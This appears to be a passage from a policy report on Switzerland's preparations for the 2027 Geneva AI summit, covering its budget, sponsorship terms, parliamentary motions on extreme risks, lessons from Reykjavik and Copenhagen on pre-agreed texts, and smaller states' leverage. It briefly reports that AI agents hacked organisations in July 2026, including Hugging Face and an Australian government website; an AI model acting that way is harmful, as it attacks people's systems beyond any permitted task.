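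Switzerland therefore had to persuade India. Its officials had been in touch with the Indian organisers since December 2024. They co-chaired one of India's working groups, planned a joint event at the World Economic Forum in Davos and budgeted 130,000 francs for the bid, including a stand in New Delhi. Other countries also wanted the 2027 summit, and India had still not committed in December 2025. President Guy Parmelin announced Geneva as the host at the New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The custom gives a candidate good reason to support the current host's agenda and little reason to criticise a weak text.

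UVEK and EDA wanted the summit to present Swiss AI research and companies, show Switzerland as a bridge-builder, strengthen Geneva as a diplomatic centre, link AI to international law, and encourage Swiss firms to use the technology. None of these aims was specifically about frontier AI. The two departments were worried about Geneva because the UN's headquarters was trying to move digital policy to New York and other governments, especially in the Gulf, were courting international organisations.

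### The decisions of August 2026

On 12 August the Federal Council (2026) chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. It wants the summit to produce partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that last beyond June 2027.

The wording of the second priority differs slightly between languages. The English version refers to the "use" of AI, whereas the French version in ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) and German-language reports also cover its development. This may just be loose translation, but a government that wanted to keep frontier model testing off the agenda could point to the English text, because the main decisions about testing come during development.

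The government also left room to change the agenda. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the federal communications office's summit page, describes the framework as "sufficiently open" to accommodate new developments. Officials had argued in December 2025 that any topics fixed then would probably be out of date within months. They were right to be cautious, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following July. However, the priorities are now so broad that almost any subject fits under one of them, so they do little to narrow what ministers will discuss.

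Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, coordinates the work as the Federal Council's delegate. She is to help shape the summit's direction, recruit senior participants and suggest possible outcomes. Rösti's department leads the preparations, together with the departments for foreign affairs and economic affairs.

### Six million francs and who pays them

The Federal Council puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs. According to UVEK and EDA, Britain spent about 43 million francs on its summit and France about 11 million. Switzerland saves money by using Geneva's existing conference facilities and by scheduling the summit close to the UN's yearly AI for Good summit.

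A draft budget from December 2025, which came to 5.4 million francs including a reserve, shows what the organisers planned to buy.

| Item | Francs |
|---|---|
| Hire of the Palexpo exhibition centre and its services | 1,000,000 |
| Security, including cybersecurity | 600,000 |
| Communication and publicity | 575,000 |
| Lunches and coffee breaks for about 2,200 people | 375,000 |
| Translation | 250,000 |
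| Meetings of about five working groups | 85,000 |
| Expenses of important outside participants, such as speakers | 30,000 |

The sum for working groups understates the cost of preparation, because the departments pay for their officials' time from other budgets. The draft's lack of travel money for delegations from poorer countries matters more to smaller states, although many governments already have diplomats in Geneva who could attend.

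Companies, foundations, universities and cantons are to pay part of the cost. The Federal Council has promised that their money will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes, but sponsors do receive places at the summit. Under the sponsorship offer in the UVEK and EDA papers, a partner paying at least 250,000 francs receives a speaker's place on a panel in the official programme, six admissions to the core summit and two seats at a dinner for senior executives. A partner paying 5,000 francs receives one admission. Tickets are not on sale, so a campaign group that cannot afford to sponsor the summit needs an invitation.

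This does not break the government's promise, since a panellist has no vote on the declaration. The offer also predates the August decision, and its terms may have changed. But a price list for admissions will not reassure critics of the earlier summits, who complained that companies had better access than civil society.

### Why ministers and not presidents

Switzerland mainly wants governments to send the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state or government, and will also invite representatives of previous host countries. Rösti described this as a way to have "concrete" discussions, cash.ch reported in September.

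Internal papers show that in 2025 UVEK and EDA recommended a ministerial summit on grounds of cost and benefit, because security, protocol and hospitality for leaders would add several million francs. They conceded that the leaders' summits at Bletchley and Paris had attracted far more attention than Seoul. But they thought that Switzerland, which has no powerful president, would lose less by hosting ministers than a large country that has one. Rösti's argument about concrete discussions may be sincere, but the departments did not use it when they made the choice.

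They also wrote that the choice would set no precedent because Seoul had been a ministerial summit. That is only partly true, since leaders met by video on Seoul's first day and issued their own declaration.

A minister who works on AI all year should be able to discuss testing standards in more detail than a president could. But a leader's planned arrival puts pressure on officials to finish a text, and there will be less of that pressure in Geneva. A ministerial meeting may also suit smaller states. At Bletchley and Seoul, the host separated its close partners from everyone else through the leaders' sessions, and Switzerland does not plan to hold one.

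*Genf als Bühne*, an interview with Ambassador Thomas Schneider of the communications office by the Swiss engineering academy SATW, presents Switzerland as a fair mediator between the major power blocs. To play that role, Switzerland needs ministers from both Washington and Beijing, or at least officials who can speak for them. Private groups have already begun to promote the summit in China. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace reports in *Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026) that its founder, Daniel Stauffacher, spoke on extreme AI risks and the road to Geneva at a conference in Wuzhen on 4 November, at the invitation of China's internet regulator.

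### A declaration for the Emirates to develop

In September Rösti told an industry meeting in Bern that he did not want to promise too much, "but we don't want to negotiate anything unfinished" (Blick, 2026, translated from German). He said the aim was a joint declaration, which governments would develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates. This went beyond the August announcement, which covered partnerships and initiatives but not a declaration.

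Rösti's remark about unfinished business may mean that he wants officials to complete the text before ministers arrive, or that he wants to leave out subjects on which governments are far apart. The early plans support the first interpretation, because the working groups were supposed to achieve concrete progress before the summit, such as declarations or agreements. His warning against promising too much fits the second better. Officials could finish a text on testing methods by June if they started early enough, but a rule that excluded every disputed subject would probably exclude binding limits on frontier AI developers.

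Passing the declaration on to the Emirates is meant to give the series some continuity. With the next host known this early, the two governments have time to plan together, much as Velasco and colleagues recommended. The Emirates also signed the September call by Finland and Norway, which suggests some interest in controls on frontier models. But nothing obliges the Emirates to take up the Swiss text. Under Rösti's plan, governments may also put off the difficult passages in Geneva because they can return to them in 2028.

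He himself prefers few rules. He told Blick that he did not want to "choke off" innovation, that too much regulation could keep companies away from Switzerland, and that the country's direct democracy could absorb risks without it. He wanted companies to set their own guidelines for trustworthy use of AI. According to cash.ch, his first goal for the summit was to make Switzerland attractive to AI companies, and his second was progress in international cooperation.

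### The motions from parliament

In early October, members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, asked the government to focus the summit on global AI risks, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. They argued that being a good host was not enough, and that Switzerland needed more resources and an explicit target to work towards verifiable results. Gerhard Andrey, a Green, called extreme risks particularly urgent. Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party pointed to automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

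They put their demands into several motions. As cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* describes them, these would instruct the Federal Council to do three things:

- work actively in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, with the standards depending on what a model can do and what effects it has
- support the development of an international network that ensures shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification
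- strengthen Swiss projects for technical infrastructure

In a position published on 19 November, the Federal Council said it was ready to accept the motions but gave no reasons. Andrey confirmed in a column for Inside IT on 25 November that the government was recommending acceptance. A Swiss motion binds the government only if both the National Council and the Council of States approve it, and the National Council had not yet voted. The government had therefore agreed to the demands but was not yet obliged to carry them out.

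Andrey wrote that the Federal Council had "got an appetite" after initial hesitation and now spoke more ambitiously about the summit at public events. He is a sponsor of the motions, so he has an interest in describing them as a success. The change may be smaller than he suggests, because Rösti had already said that Switzerland would promote minimal international regulation, which could include minimum standards for a few very capable models. Rösti's wish to let companies set their own rules is harder to reconcile with independent evaluation. However, he was speaking mainly about how companies use AI, while the motions concern the developers of the most powerful models, none of which is Swiss.

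Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories filed a motion asking the Federal Council to use the summit to start an international process towards a legally binding agreement on severe AI risks that would be as ambitious as possible. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the Federal Council opposed the motion, although it shared some of the concern behind it. Six days later it accepted the demand for minimum standards. It could therefore support common tests and thresholds in Geneva without asking other governments to accept new legal duties. Washington would also find it easier to join such an arrangement.

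Even if both chambers approve the motions, the government would only have to work towards standards. It could try sincerely and still fail, because the United States and China can refuse. The demand for verifiable results would be easier to enforce if parliament defined what counts as a verifiable result. Unlike another promise to cooperate, a published test method or a list of laboratories that accept each other's findings would qualify.

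### What outside groups asked for

In April 2026 two Swiss organisations, the AI conference GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, collected ideas for the summit through an invitation-only round table and 55 written submissions. Their *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises the contributions, which do not represent the public or the whole research community. Schneider and another Swiss ambassador co-moderated the round table, so the government heard the criticism directly.

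Contributors were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation. They wanted a few tools that other countries could reuse, such as templates for auditing AI systems, training in how AI works, and pilot projects. Some called for methods of classifying risks and evaluating safety that work across jurisdictions, which is close to what the motions demand. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace concluded that Geneva should not become a universal treaty process, which is also the government's position but not de Ventura's.

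| Request | Swiss position |
|---|---|
| Reusable tools, and more than a declaration | Partnerships and initiatives planned, together with a joint declaration |
| A mechanism to follow up results | Further work on the declaration in the Emirates in 2028 |
| Openness about how the host sets the agenda and picks participants | Public consultations and preparatory events; entry to the core summit by invitation |
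| Access and training for smaller states and developing countries | "Prosperity and progress for all" is a priority; no travel money in the draft budget |
| Attention to military uses of AI | Not named in either priority |

The biggest gap is over military AI. Contributors saw Geneva as a natural place to discuss it because of the city's ties to humanitarian law. The Fondation pour Genève (2026), which promotes the city's international role, wrote in its newsletter that Geneva was well placed to propose rules for the use of AI in war and was determined to do so at the summit. Nothing in the federal government's August decision goes that far. The UN and Barbados kept the subject off the programme of their Bridgetown summit, which was not part of this series. Switzerland may do the same if it wants the major powers to come.

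Switzerland has been more open than some earlier hosts. The government informed interested groups in October 2025, before it had secured the summit, and by December officials had received more than 80 suggestions for topics from inside and outside the administration. Anyone may propose an event for the preparatory series, called Road to Geneva. But contributors also wanted to know how their suggestions would affect the results, which is hard to trace when the two priorities are so broad.

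Some people outside government do not want the summit to focus on danger. *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*, published by Digital Watch in early 2026, expressed the hope that Geneva would move away from "polarised debates about doom or blind acceleration". Andrey answers this kind of objection by arguing that trust makes innovation possible, because hospitals, power grid operators and public offices will not adopt systems they cannot rely on. He proposes that a Swiss cybersecurity test institute become an independent examiner of AI models, and that regulators negotiate common rules for the most critical AI systems in Geneva, as they do for banks in Basel. Switzerland could start on the test institute before the summit, with its own money.

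### What remains to be decided

| Decision | Who takes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to change the plans or add resources | Federal Council | A draft decision from December 2025 asks for a progress report by the end of 2026 |
| The motions on extreme risks | National Council, then Council of States | No later than spring 2027, if they are to influence the text |
| Subjects of the working groups | Swiss organisers | Planning was due to begin in September 2026 |
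| Guest list for the core summit | Swiss organisers | No date in the early timeline |
| Wording of the declaration | Participating governments | Before 21 June 2027, if Rösti meant that it should be finished on arrival |

The most urgent decision is which subjects the working groups will cover, because the groups would have to prepare any standards that ministers approve. The early plans allowed each group online sessions and one meeting in person, which is very little time to agree on how to test a frontier model. The Swiss government could build on the existing network of safety institutes, though China does not belong to it.

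If EU governments keep to the timetable they followed for the Paris summit, they will authorise negotiations by mid-April 2027 and see a first Swiss draft in late May. That would leave little time to use the fuller scientific report due that month at the UN's Global Dialogue in New York.

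## Must the outcome be agreed before the summit?

Albert Rösti has said that Switzerland does not want to negotiate anything unfinished in Geneva, and most sherpas would consider that common sense. Officials finished the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations before those summits opened, and the United States and China signed both. But in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik without a shared draft. They went home without an agreement, but signed a major arms-control treaty fourteen months later.

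### Reasons to settle the text first

Leaders have very little time at a summit and know most subjects only in outline. When White House officials prepared Reagan for a later meeting with Gorbachev, they compiled detailed papers on every topic that might come up, then cut each to a page or two, and the briefing book was still four to five inches thick (Los Angeles Times, 1987). A leader with two pages on a subject can choose between options that officials have defined, but can hardly draft a testing standard. Large meetings leave even less time. If 28 governments each spoke for five minutes about one disputed paragraph, the round would take more than two hours.

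Failure in public is also damaging. Officials who discover a disagreement three weeks before a summit can drop a sentence without anyone noticing, whereas in Paris in 2025 the American and British refusals to sign became the main news. Even agreeing to meet can look like weakness. Before Reykjavik, a White House adviser warned that the early date might suggest the Soviets could extract concessions in return for a summit (Sestanovich, 1986, *The Iceland Pre-Summit*).

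Each government also needs to know what it can get approved at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international bargaining as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at the first level, and at the second each has to win over the people at home whose consent matters, such as a parliament, a ministry, the army or an industry. That consent can be informal. A government's "win-set", in Putnam's term, is the set of all agreements that would be approved at home in a yes-or-no decision. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

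Suppose two governments are negotiating how many weeks developers must give outside testers before releasing a model. The first could win approval at home for up to four weeks, and the second needs at least two, so they can agree on anything from two to four. If an election in the first country then brings in a government that can accept at most one week, they cannot agree on any number, however well officials draft the text.

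Putnam's example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany promised extra spending or tax cuts worth 1 per cent of its national product, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding and used the summit to overcome its opponents. American negotiators occasionally invited their counterparts to press them harder. President Carter said that each leader had been careful "not to promise more than he can deliver", and the governments carried out nearly everything they had promised.

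A leader who promises too much may have to break the promise against his will, which Putnam called involuntary defection. Preparation reduces that risk because officials can test a draft at home first. Once the text is ready, it is hard to change, because any amendment counts as a rejection until every other party has accepted it, and some of them may have to seek approval again. EU governments took about two months to authorise and approve the 2025 Paris statement. France changed one sentence afterwards, so small edits were still possible, but a major rewrite on the last night would have left the Commission without authority to sign.

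### Reasons not to wait for a finished text

Critics usually complain that agreed texts contain only what the most reluctant participant will accept. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, see this danger in the UN's practice of deciding by consensus. For example, negotiators removed the word "dangerous" from the draft for the Bletchley AI summit, and the word "risk" never appears in the New Delhi AI summit's declaration.

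But this is mainly an objection to requiring everyone's consent, since leaders who negotiated the text at the summit itself would need the same signatures. Early talks may still help reluctant governments, which can contest the wording in detail and in private. If few deals would be approved at home, these governments can also use that as leverage, saying that they would like to accept a proposal but could never get it approved.

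The objection about late changes is more serious. France prepared its 2025 statement with input from one American administration and presented it to another, which could accept a different range of agreements. By the time France most needed to change the text, EU governments were completing their approval, which made changes hardest. The technology also moves quickly, so Switzerland left room to change its agenda for 2027.

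Governments that wait for agreement before holding a summit may never meet. Gorbachev proposed the Reykjavik meeting because the regular talks had stalled. In a now declassified letter to Reagan, he complained that the two countries had not moved "an inch closer to an agreement on arms reduction" since their first summit in 1985 (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006, *The Reykjavik File*). Negotiators can concede only what their instructions allow, and sometimes only the leaders can change those instructions.

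### Reykjavik, 1986

Gorbachev sent his letter on 15 September, suggesting that he and Reagan meet soon, perhaps in Iceland or London. Reagan accepted on condition that the Soviet authorities release the American journalist Nicholas Daniloff, whom they had accused of spying, and 25 dissidents. Gorbachev agreed, and the two leaders met on 11 October, less than four weeks after the letter.

Each government prepared thoroughly, but on its own. Gorbachev told his staff to write a position with "breakthrough potential" that would lead to eliminating all nuclear weapons. He also told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, that the meeting might fail. The US secretary of state, George Shultz, told Reagan to expect no agreement, only preparations for a later summit in the United States. In its briefing book, his department assumed that the best likely result was a compromise on the number of ballistic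 missile warheads, between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400.

Gorbachev proposed far more than that. He wanted to halve strategic nuclear weapons, remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and keep both countries for ten years in the treaty that restricted missile defences. Military experts from the two sides negotiated through that night. Reagan had met the American negotiators at the US embassy to instruct them, according to the *Editorial Note* by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, but they still worked mainly from American proposals made in January. The experts' paper recorded the disagreements but left out the points on which the leaders had come closer.

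On the second day Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. They failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine testing of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence system, to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Klein, who recounts the meeting for the History channel, quotes the view that "it came down to that one word", "laboratory". The Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov had told the Americans that their terms required "an exceptional level of trust".

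Eighteen days later, the Politburo discussed allowing tests in the air and on the ground, but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton judge that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's position on research, but that it was too late for a deal because the Iran-Contra scandal was about to damage Reagan and force out some of his aides. If experts had explored before the summit which tests each side could tolerate, they might have found this compromise in time.

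On the other hand, careful preparation might have prevented the conversation about abolishing nuclear weapons, since few officials in either capital would have put that goal in a draft. The American military soon objected that eliminating ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces, so a deal signed in Reykjavik might have ended in involuntary defection.

The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987. Wikipedia's *Reykjavík Summit* notes that participants and observers credit the meeting with making the treaty possible, and that Gorbachev's acceptance of on-site inspections was a significant step. A treaty reducing long-range weapons followed in 1991. The unprepared meeting was only part of the reason for these successes, because arms negotiators from the two countries had been meeting in Geneva since March 1985, according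 to the Office of the Historian, and could continue where the leaders had stopped. When Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Shenzhen in November 2026, neither government named a team of technical negotiators that could continue their discussions.

### Copenhagen, 2009

Governments prepared for the Copenhagen climate conference for two years and still arrived without a text that leaders could sign. They wanted to agree on action beyond 2012, when the first targets under the Kyoto Protocol would expire. Two working groups had prepared drafts, one of which had grown to nearly 200 pages with thousands of brackets, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). Down To Earth's *The Danish proposal surfaces* explained that brackets mark wording that at least one government has not accepted, and that negotiators trade concessions until no brackets are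 left.

Denmark, the host, had quietly written a shorter text and reportedly shown it to selected countries in November. The Guardian published a leaked version in the first week. Miller (2009) reported in *Tempers Rise over Danish Text at Climate Summit* that Yvo de Boer, the UN's climate chief, played down the 13-page document as a "basis for discussion", but that developing countries were angry. Denmark had drafted it outside the UN process, in which every country is supposed to help write the text.

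Early on 16 December 2009, one working group passed on its draft as "unfinished business" (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 15 December 2009*, 2009). The same day, Denmark announced that it would present two texts of its own. Many governments objected, and the conference lost a day of negotiating time before it agreed to use only the working groups' drafts. That decision protected each country's part in the drafting, but the drafts were too long and had too much bracketed (not yet agreed) text for the roughly 115 arriving leaders to negotiate.

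Denmark then selected 26 leaders to write an accord, according to *Copenhagen and After* (2013), which gives the view of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. The leaders agreed on the accord late on Friday 18 December, and President Barack Obama announced it and flew home before the other delegations had formally received it. *Copenhagen and the consequences*, an article in the journal Intereconomics, recounts that leaders left around midnight because they assumed adoption was a formality.

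At three in the morning, the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, gave delegates an hour to read the Copenhagen Accord. Many had never seen it, according to a Harvard Kennedy School case study. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan objected to its content or to how the leaders had produced it. Most governments wanted to adopt it, including those speaking for the small island, African and least developed states. But the conference could act only by consensus, so after more than seven hours it only "took note" of the accord. Countries could then choose whether to add their names.

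On the opening day, Papua New Guinea had proposed deciding by a two-thirds majority, arguing that consensus on "the lowest common denominator" was "gravely negligent" given the danger. Other governments did not agree, and at the end five or six objectors, by the American count, prevented adoption.

South Centre argues that the host should have used the two weeks to close as many gaps as possible, then sent the working groups' drafts back for further work with a deadline in 2010. That would have been more orderly, but another six or twelve months would probably not have settled disputes that two years had not. The leaders did contribute an accord that included a goal of limiting warming to 2°C, $30 billion for developing countries over three years, and a target of $100 billion a year by 2020. Governments adopted much of it as formal decisions at the next conference, in Cancún.

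Copenhagen shows that long preparation can still leave leaders with nothing to sign, and that a host can make matters worse by settling a text with a few governments when every government has a veto. Hosts of AI summits run less risk when they circulate their own drafts, because a government that objects can refuse to sign but cannot stop the others from signing.

### The AI meetings compared

| Meeting | Settled beforehand | Who refused or stayed out | How specific the text was |
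|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Agenda and text | No participating government | Direct about risks, general about action |
| Bletchley testing plan, 2023 | Group chosen by the host; progress on the text not public | China, which was outside the group | Outside testing of the companies' next models |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | Agenda and text | China was not invited | Safety institutes to be created and linked |
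| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Agenda; progress on the text not public | China | Principles |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Text approved by EU governments, without secure US or British consent | United States and United Kingdom | One short paragraph on safety |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Agenda and text | Neither major power | Voluntary products, mostly noted |
| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Themes; no negotiated text planned | Nobody had to sign | No joint text |
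| Finland and Norway's call, September 2026 | Text written by the sponsors | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India | Clear demands without deadlines |
| US–China summit, September 2026 | Apparently the wording on the dialogue's purpose | Neither; each published its own account | Incident channel without a definition of "incident" |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Drafting history not public | Four governments at the meeting had not signed by the next day | Tasks for each group, no timetable |
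| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | No public draft | Neither | Guardrails without content |
| Bridgetown, November 2026 | No negotiated text; military uses off the programme | Nobody had to sign | Six elements for later discussion |

Early agreement evidently does not make a text specific. Officials finished the New Delhi declaration early, and it is among the vaguest. The more practical texts came from groups whose members the host or sponsors had chosen, or who had joined by signing. Early agreement also does not secure signatures unless the key governments have accepted the text. The EU approved the Paris text, but the United States still did not sign it.

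Twelve entries are too few to measure the effect of preparation, and they are not independent. The same governments appear repeatedly, each host could learn from the previous one, and the United States changed president between Seoul and Paris. The hosts also chose the guests and the level of ambition, so an early text and a full list of signatures may both result from a cautious host asking for little. The table also omits summits that were never called because officials could not agree. Reykjavik and Copenhagen are similarly weak evidence, because people remember them for their drama.

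The Paris summit shows that a nearly finished text doesn't guarantee success, and Reykjavik was not wasted even though it lacked one. At none of the AI summits did many leaders arrive with an open text and try to finish it themselves, so these cases can't show how that would turn out.

### Does progress need a crisis?

Preparation may matter less than whether the major powers want an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London institute Chatham House, believe that better-designed summits cannot overcome the present rivalry between the United States and China. They argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only when the harm from inaction becomes too great. Just Security's *The tragedy of AI governance* presents a similar choice: either change the incentives of companies and states or wait for a crisis.

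They base the argument on earlier disasters. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident led to binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to stricter international rules for banks. They think a crisis produces lasting rules if people see it as a shared threat, someone has authority to act that others accept, suitable institutions already exist, and the main governments' interests align.

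These conditions are often missing in their other cases. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reformed its response to cyberattacks, but the attack led to little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count, but governments responded separately. A disaster is therefore not enough, as Wilkinson and colleagues accept.

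The events of 2026 are a partial test. After AI agents hacked into organisations that July, governments issued two open calls, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, and the UN and Barbados held a special summit. Finland, Norway and the UN cited such incidents. Governments also became more willing to discuss loss of control, which the Paris and New Delhi texts had left out.

Some of this activity had begun earlier, however. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold AI talks, and President Macron traced his initiative to contacts in June. The day after Xi's visit ended in September, Trump was still promising not to slow American AI development. By early December, governments had adopted no binding international rule in response to the attacks, whereas five months after Chernobyl they had adopted a binding convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents.

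These events support a modest version of the claim, that incidents attract attention and make particular dangers easier to discuss. They do not show that a crisis brings binding cooperation, but they do not refute it either, because the attacks did not paralyse a financial system, cause mass casualties or harm the United States and China equally. Supporters can always say that a crisis was too small, which makes the argument hard to test. It would be easier to test if they said beforehand how much damage they think it would take to change American or Chinese policy.

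Wilkinson and colleagues' practical advice is useful even if their prediction is wrong. They recommend drafting treaties and agreements that governments can adopt quickly after a crisis, giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and setting up diplomatic back-channels. Governments would then settle much of the text before knowing when they would meet to adopt it.

### Agenda, text and limits

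People who say that a summit needs an agreed outcome may mean that governments must first settle the agenda, the text they will publish, or the limits of the talks. The limits are the subjects that nobody will raise and the concessions that nobody will request. Depending on its purpose, a summit can do well with only one of these three settled.

A declaration can gather many signatures only if its text is close to final before the leaders arrive. The governments whose signatures matter most must have accepted it, and the officials who accepted it must still represent those governments when the summit takes place. Bletchley and New Delhi met these conditions, but Paris did not. A host that cannot meet them can publish a statement in its own name or seek signatures from a smaller group.

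A universal exchange such as the Global Dialogue needs only an agenda. Governments can state their disagreements openly because they have no common text to protect. The hosts at Bridgetown were similarly free in what they proposed.

Agreeing beforehand what a summit will not discuss can persuade a reluctant power to attend. In 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing showed any wish to discuss slowing its own developers, but with that subject excluded they could talk about accidents and misuse. If the excluded subject is the main source of danger, however, the summit will leave it unaddressed. Governments can reduce this problem by telling each other privately how far they are willing to go, while keeping the subject open. At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev each had a firm position on missile defence, and it would have helped each to know before the last afternoon how firm the other's was.

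If two leaders want to change a relationship, agreeing on a text before the summit may keep them within their officials' old instructions. The Reykjavik summit suggests that they should agree on the main subject beforehand, bring technical experts and leave the wording open. They also need negotiators who can continue the talks afterwards. Trump and Xi also left the wording open in Shenzhen, but they had not defined "minimal safeguards", so it is hard to say what their officials should now negotiate.

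An incident channel needs the most detailed text, because officials cannot negotiate its rules during an attack. They need to know who answers the call, what counts as an incident, what evidence the caller must share, and who can order a company to shut down a system. The United States and China could settle these points without agreeing on how fast to develop AI or what to call it.

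## Who gets a seat, and how smaller states fare when major powers negotiate first

The United States and China could agree on the rules of an incident channel without consulting anyone else, and would probably finish sooner that way. But countries such as Australia, where OpenAI's agents hacked a government website, would have no say in those rules. Most countries are in the same position, and inviting more of them to the summits has done little to change that.

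### Seats, drafts and vetoes

| Meeting or text | States taking part | Developing states, apart from China | Who wrote the draft | States that signed | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 | 8 | United Kingdom | 28 | Any participant, since the host wanted every signature |
| Bletchley testing plan, 2023 | 10 | None | United Kingdom | 10 | Members of the group |
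| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 | None | The two hosts | 10 | Members of the group |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | At least 28 | At least 8 | The two hosts | 27 | Nobody; China stayed out |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 90 invited | 11 African and Latin American signatories | France | 58 | Nobody; France published it without the United States |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | At least 86 | 25 signatories from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean | India | 90 | Nobody |
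| US–China talks, 2026 | 2 | None | Each government wrote its own account | No joint text | Either government |
| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Nearly 170 | Most of them | El Salvador and Estonia, for the summary | No joint text | Nobody |
| Finland and Norway's call, 2026 | 20 at the launch | Two African states and no Latin American one | The sponsors | 32 by November | Nobody |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 10 | Sierra Leone | Drafting history not public | 17 by late November | Nobody |
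| Bridgetown, 2026 | Unclear; 150 to 250 people | Unclear | The UN and Barbados | No signatures sought | Nobody |

The number of African signatories rose from three at Bletchley to twelve in New Delhi, while hosts removed most of what the declarations said about frontier models. A text with few obligations is easier to sign, and many of the new signatories wanted access to AI more than rules for its developers, so they may not have seen the removal as a loss.

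Governments sign a summit declaration late in the process, after the host has made most of the choices. The list of governments endorsing the New Delhi declaration includes both those that co-chaired India's working groups and those that endorsed it after the summit had closed, although the latter cannot have influenced the text in the same way.

A refusal to sign also has more influence when it comes from some governments than from others. After the United States refused in Paris, India drafted a text much closer to what the Americans wanted. When Nigeria did not sign in New Delhi, there was no evidence that India offered it anything to change its position.

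Even a real veto would apply only to the text. Rwanda could have held up the Bletchley declaration, but American companies would have kept training models. Brookings quotes an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries.

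### Why a state may join a deal it dislikes

In *Ruling the world*, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber (2000) argued that governments sometimes freely join agreements that leave them worse off than if nothing had changed. In his account, some powerful states can go ahead with a new arrangement on their own, and once they do, the old situation is no longer available to anyone else. The other states can then only join or stay outside.

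Gruber's *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2009) applies the idea to the design of institutions, with European monetary cooperation as its main case. He expects an institution's terms to favour states that were fairly content with the status quo, or that had the power to end it.

In an invented example, a small state values the situation before a deal between the major powers at 5, joining the deal at 4, and staying outside it at 2. It joins because 4 is more than 2, but ends up 1 point worse off. Anyone who saw only its signature would count it as a supporter, although it would have blocked the deal if it could.

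The result can change if the deal reduces a shared danger. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of an AI disaster in which the small state would lose 4 points. Its expected loss is 2, so its position before the deal is worth 5 − 2 = 3. The major powers then make a deal that cuts the chance to 10 per cent and the expected loss to 0.4. As before, the small state loses 1 point by joining and 3 by staying outside. Joining is now worth 5 − 1 − 0.4 = 3.6, so the small state gains 0.6 from the deal, although nobody consulted it.

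| Invented case | Old situation | Joining | Staying outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared danger | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Deal cuts the chance of disaster from 50 to 10 per cent | 3 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Deal cuts the chance of disaster from 50 to 40 per cent | 3 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The small state joins in all three cases, so we cannot tell from its signature whether it has gained. With these numbers, it neither gains nor loses if the deal halves the chance of disaster to 25 per cent. A government outside the talks should therefore ask how much safer the deal would make its country, which is hard to judge without access to the test results.

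Consulting a small state could help it even when it already gains from an agreement between major powers. For example, it might have asked for early warnings of incidents, which would be a small concession for the major powers. Sometimes a state also faces no penalty for staying outside the agreement. If the US–China incident channel prevented a war over a misunderstood cyberattack, Australia and Barbados would benefit without joining.

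Other scholars accept parts of this argument. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, wrote that institutions may be structures of cooperation but also of power, good for some people and bad for others. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credited Gruber with new insights into why states join institutions that balance-of-power thinking would lead them to resist, but disagreed with his explanation of why such institutions have become more numerous and stronger. Even if Gruber is wrong about that trend, he could still be right to compare an agreement both with what its members had before and with being excluded from it.

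### Two clubs, and the value of a choice

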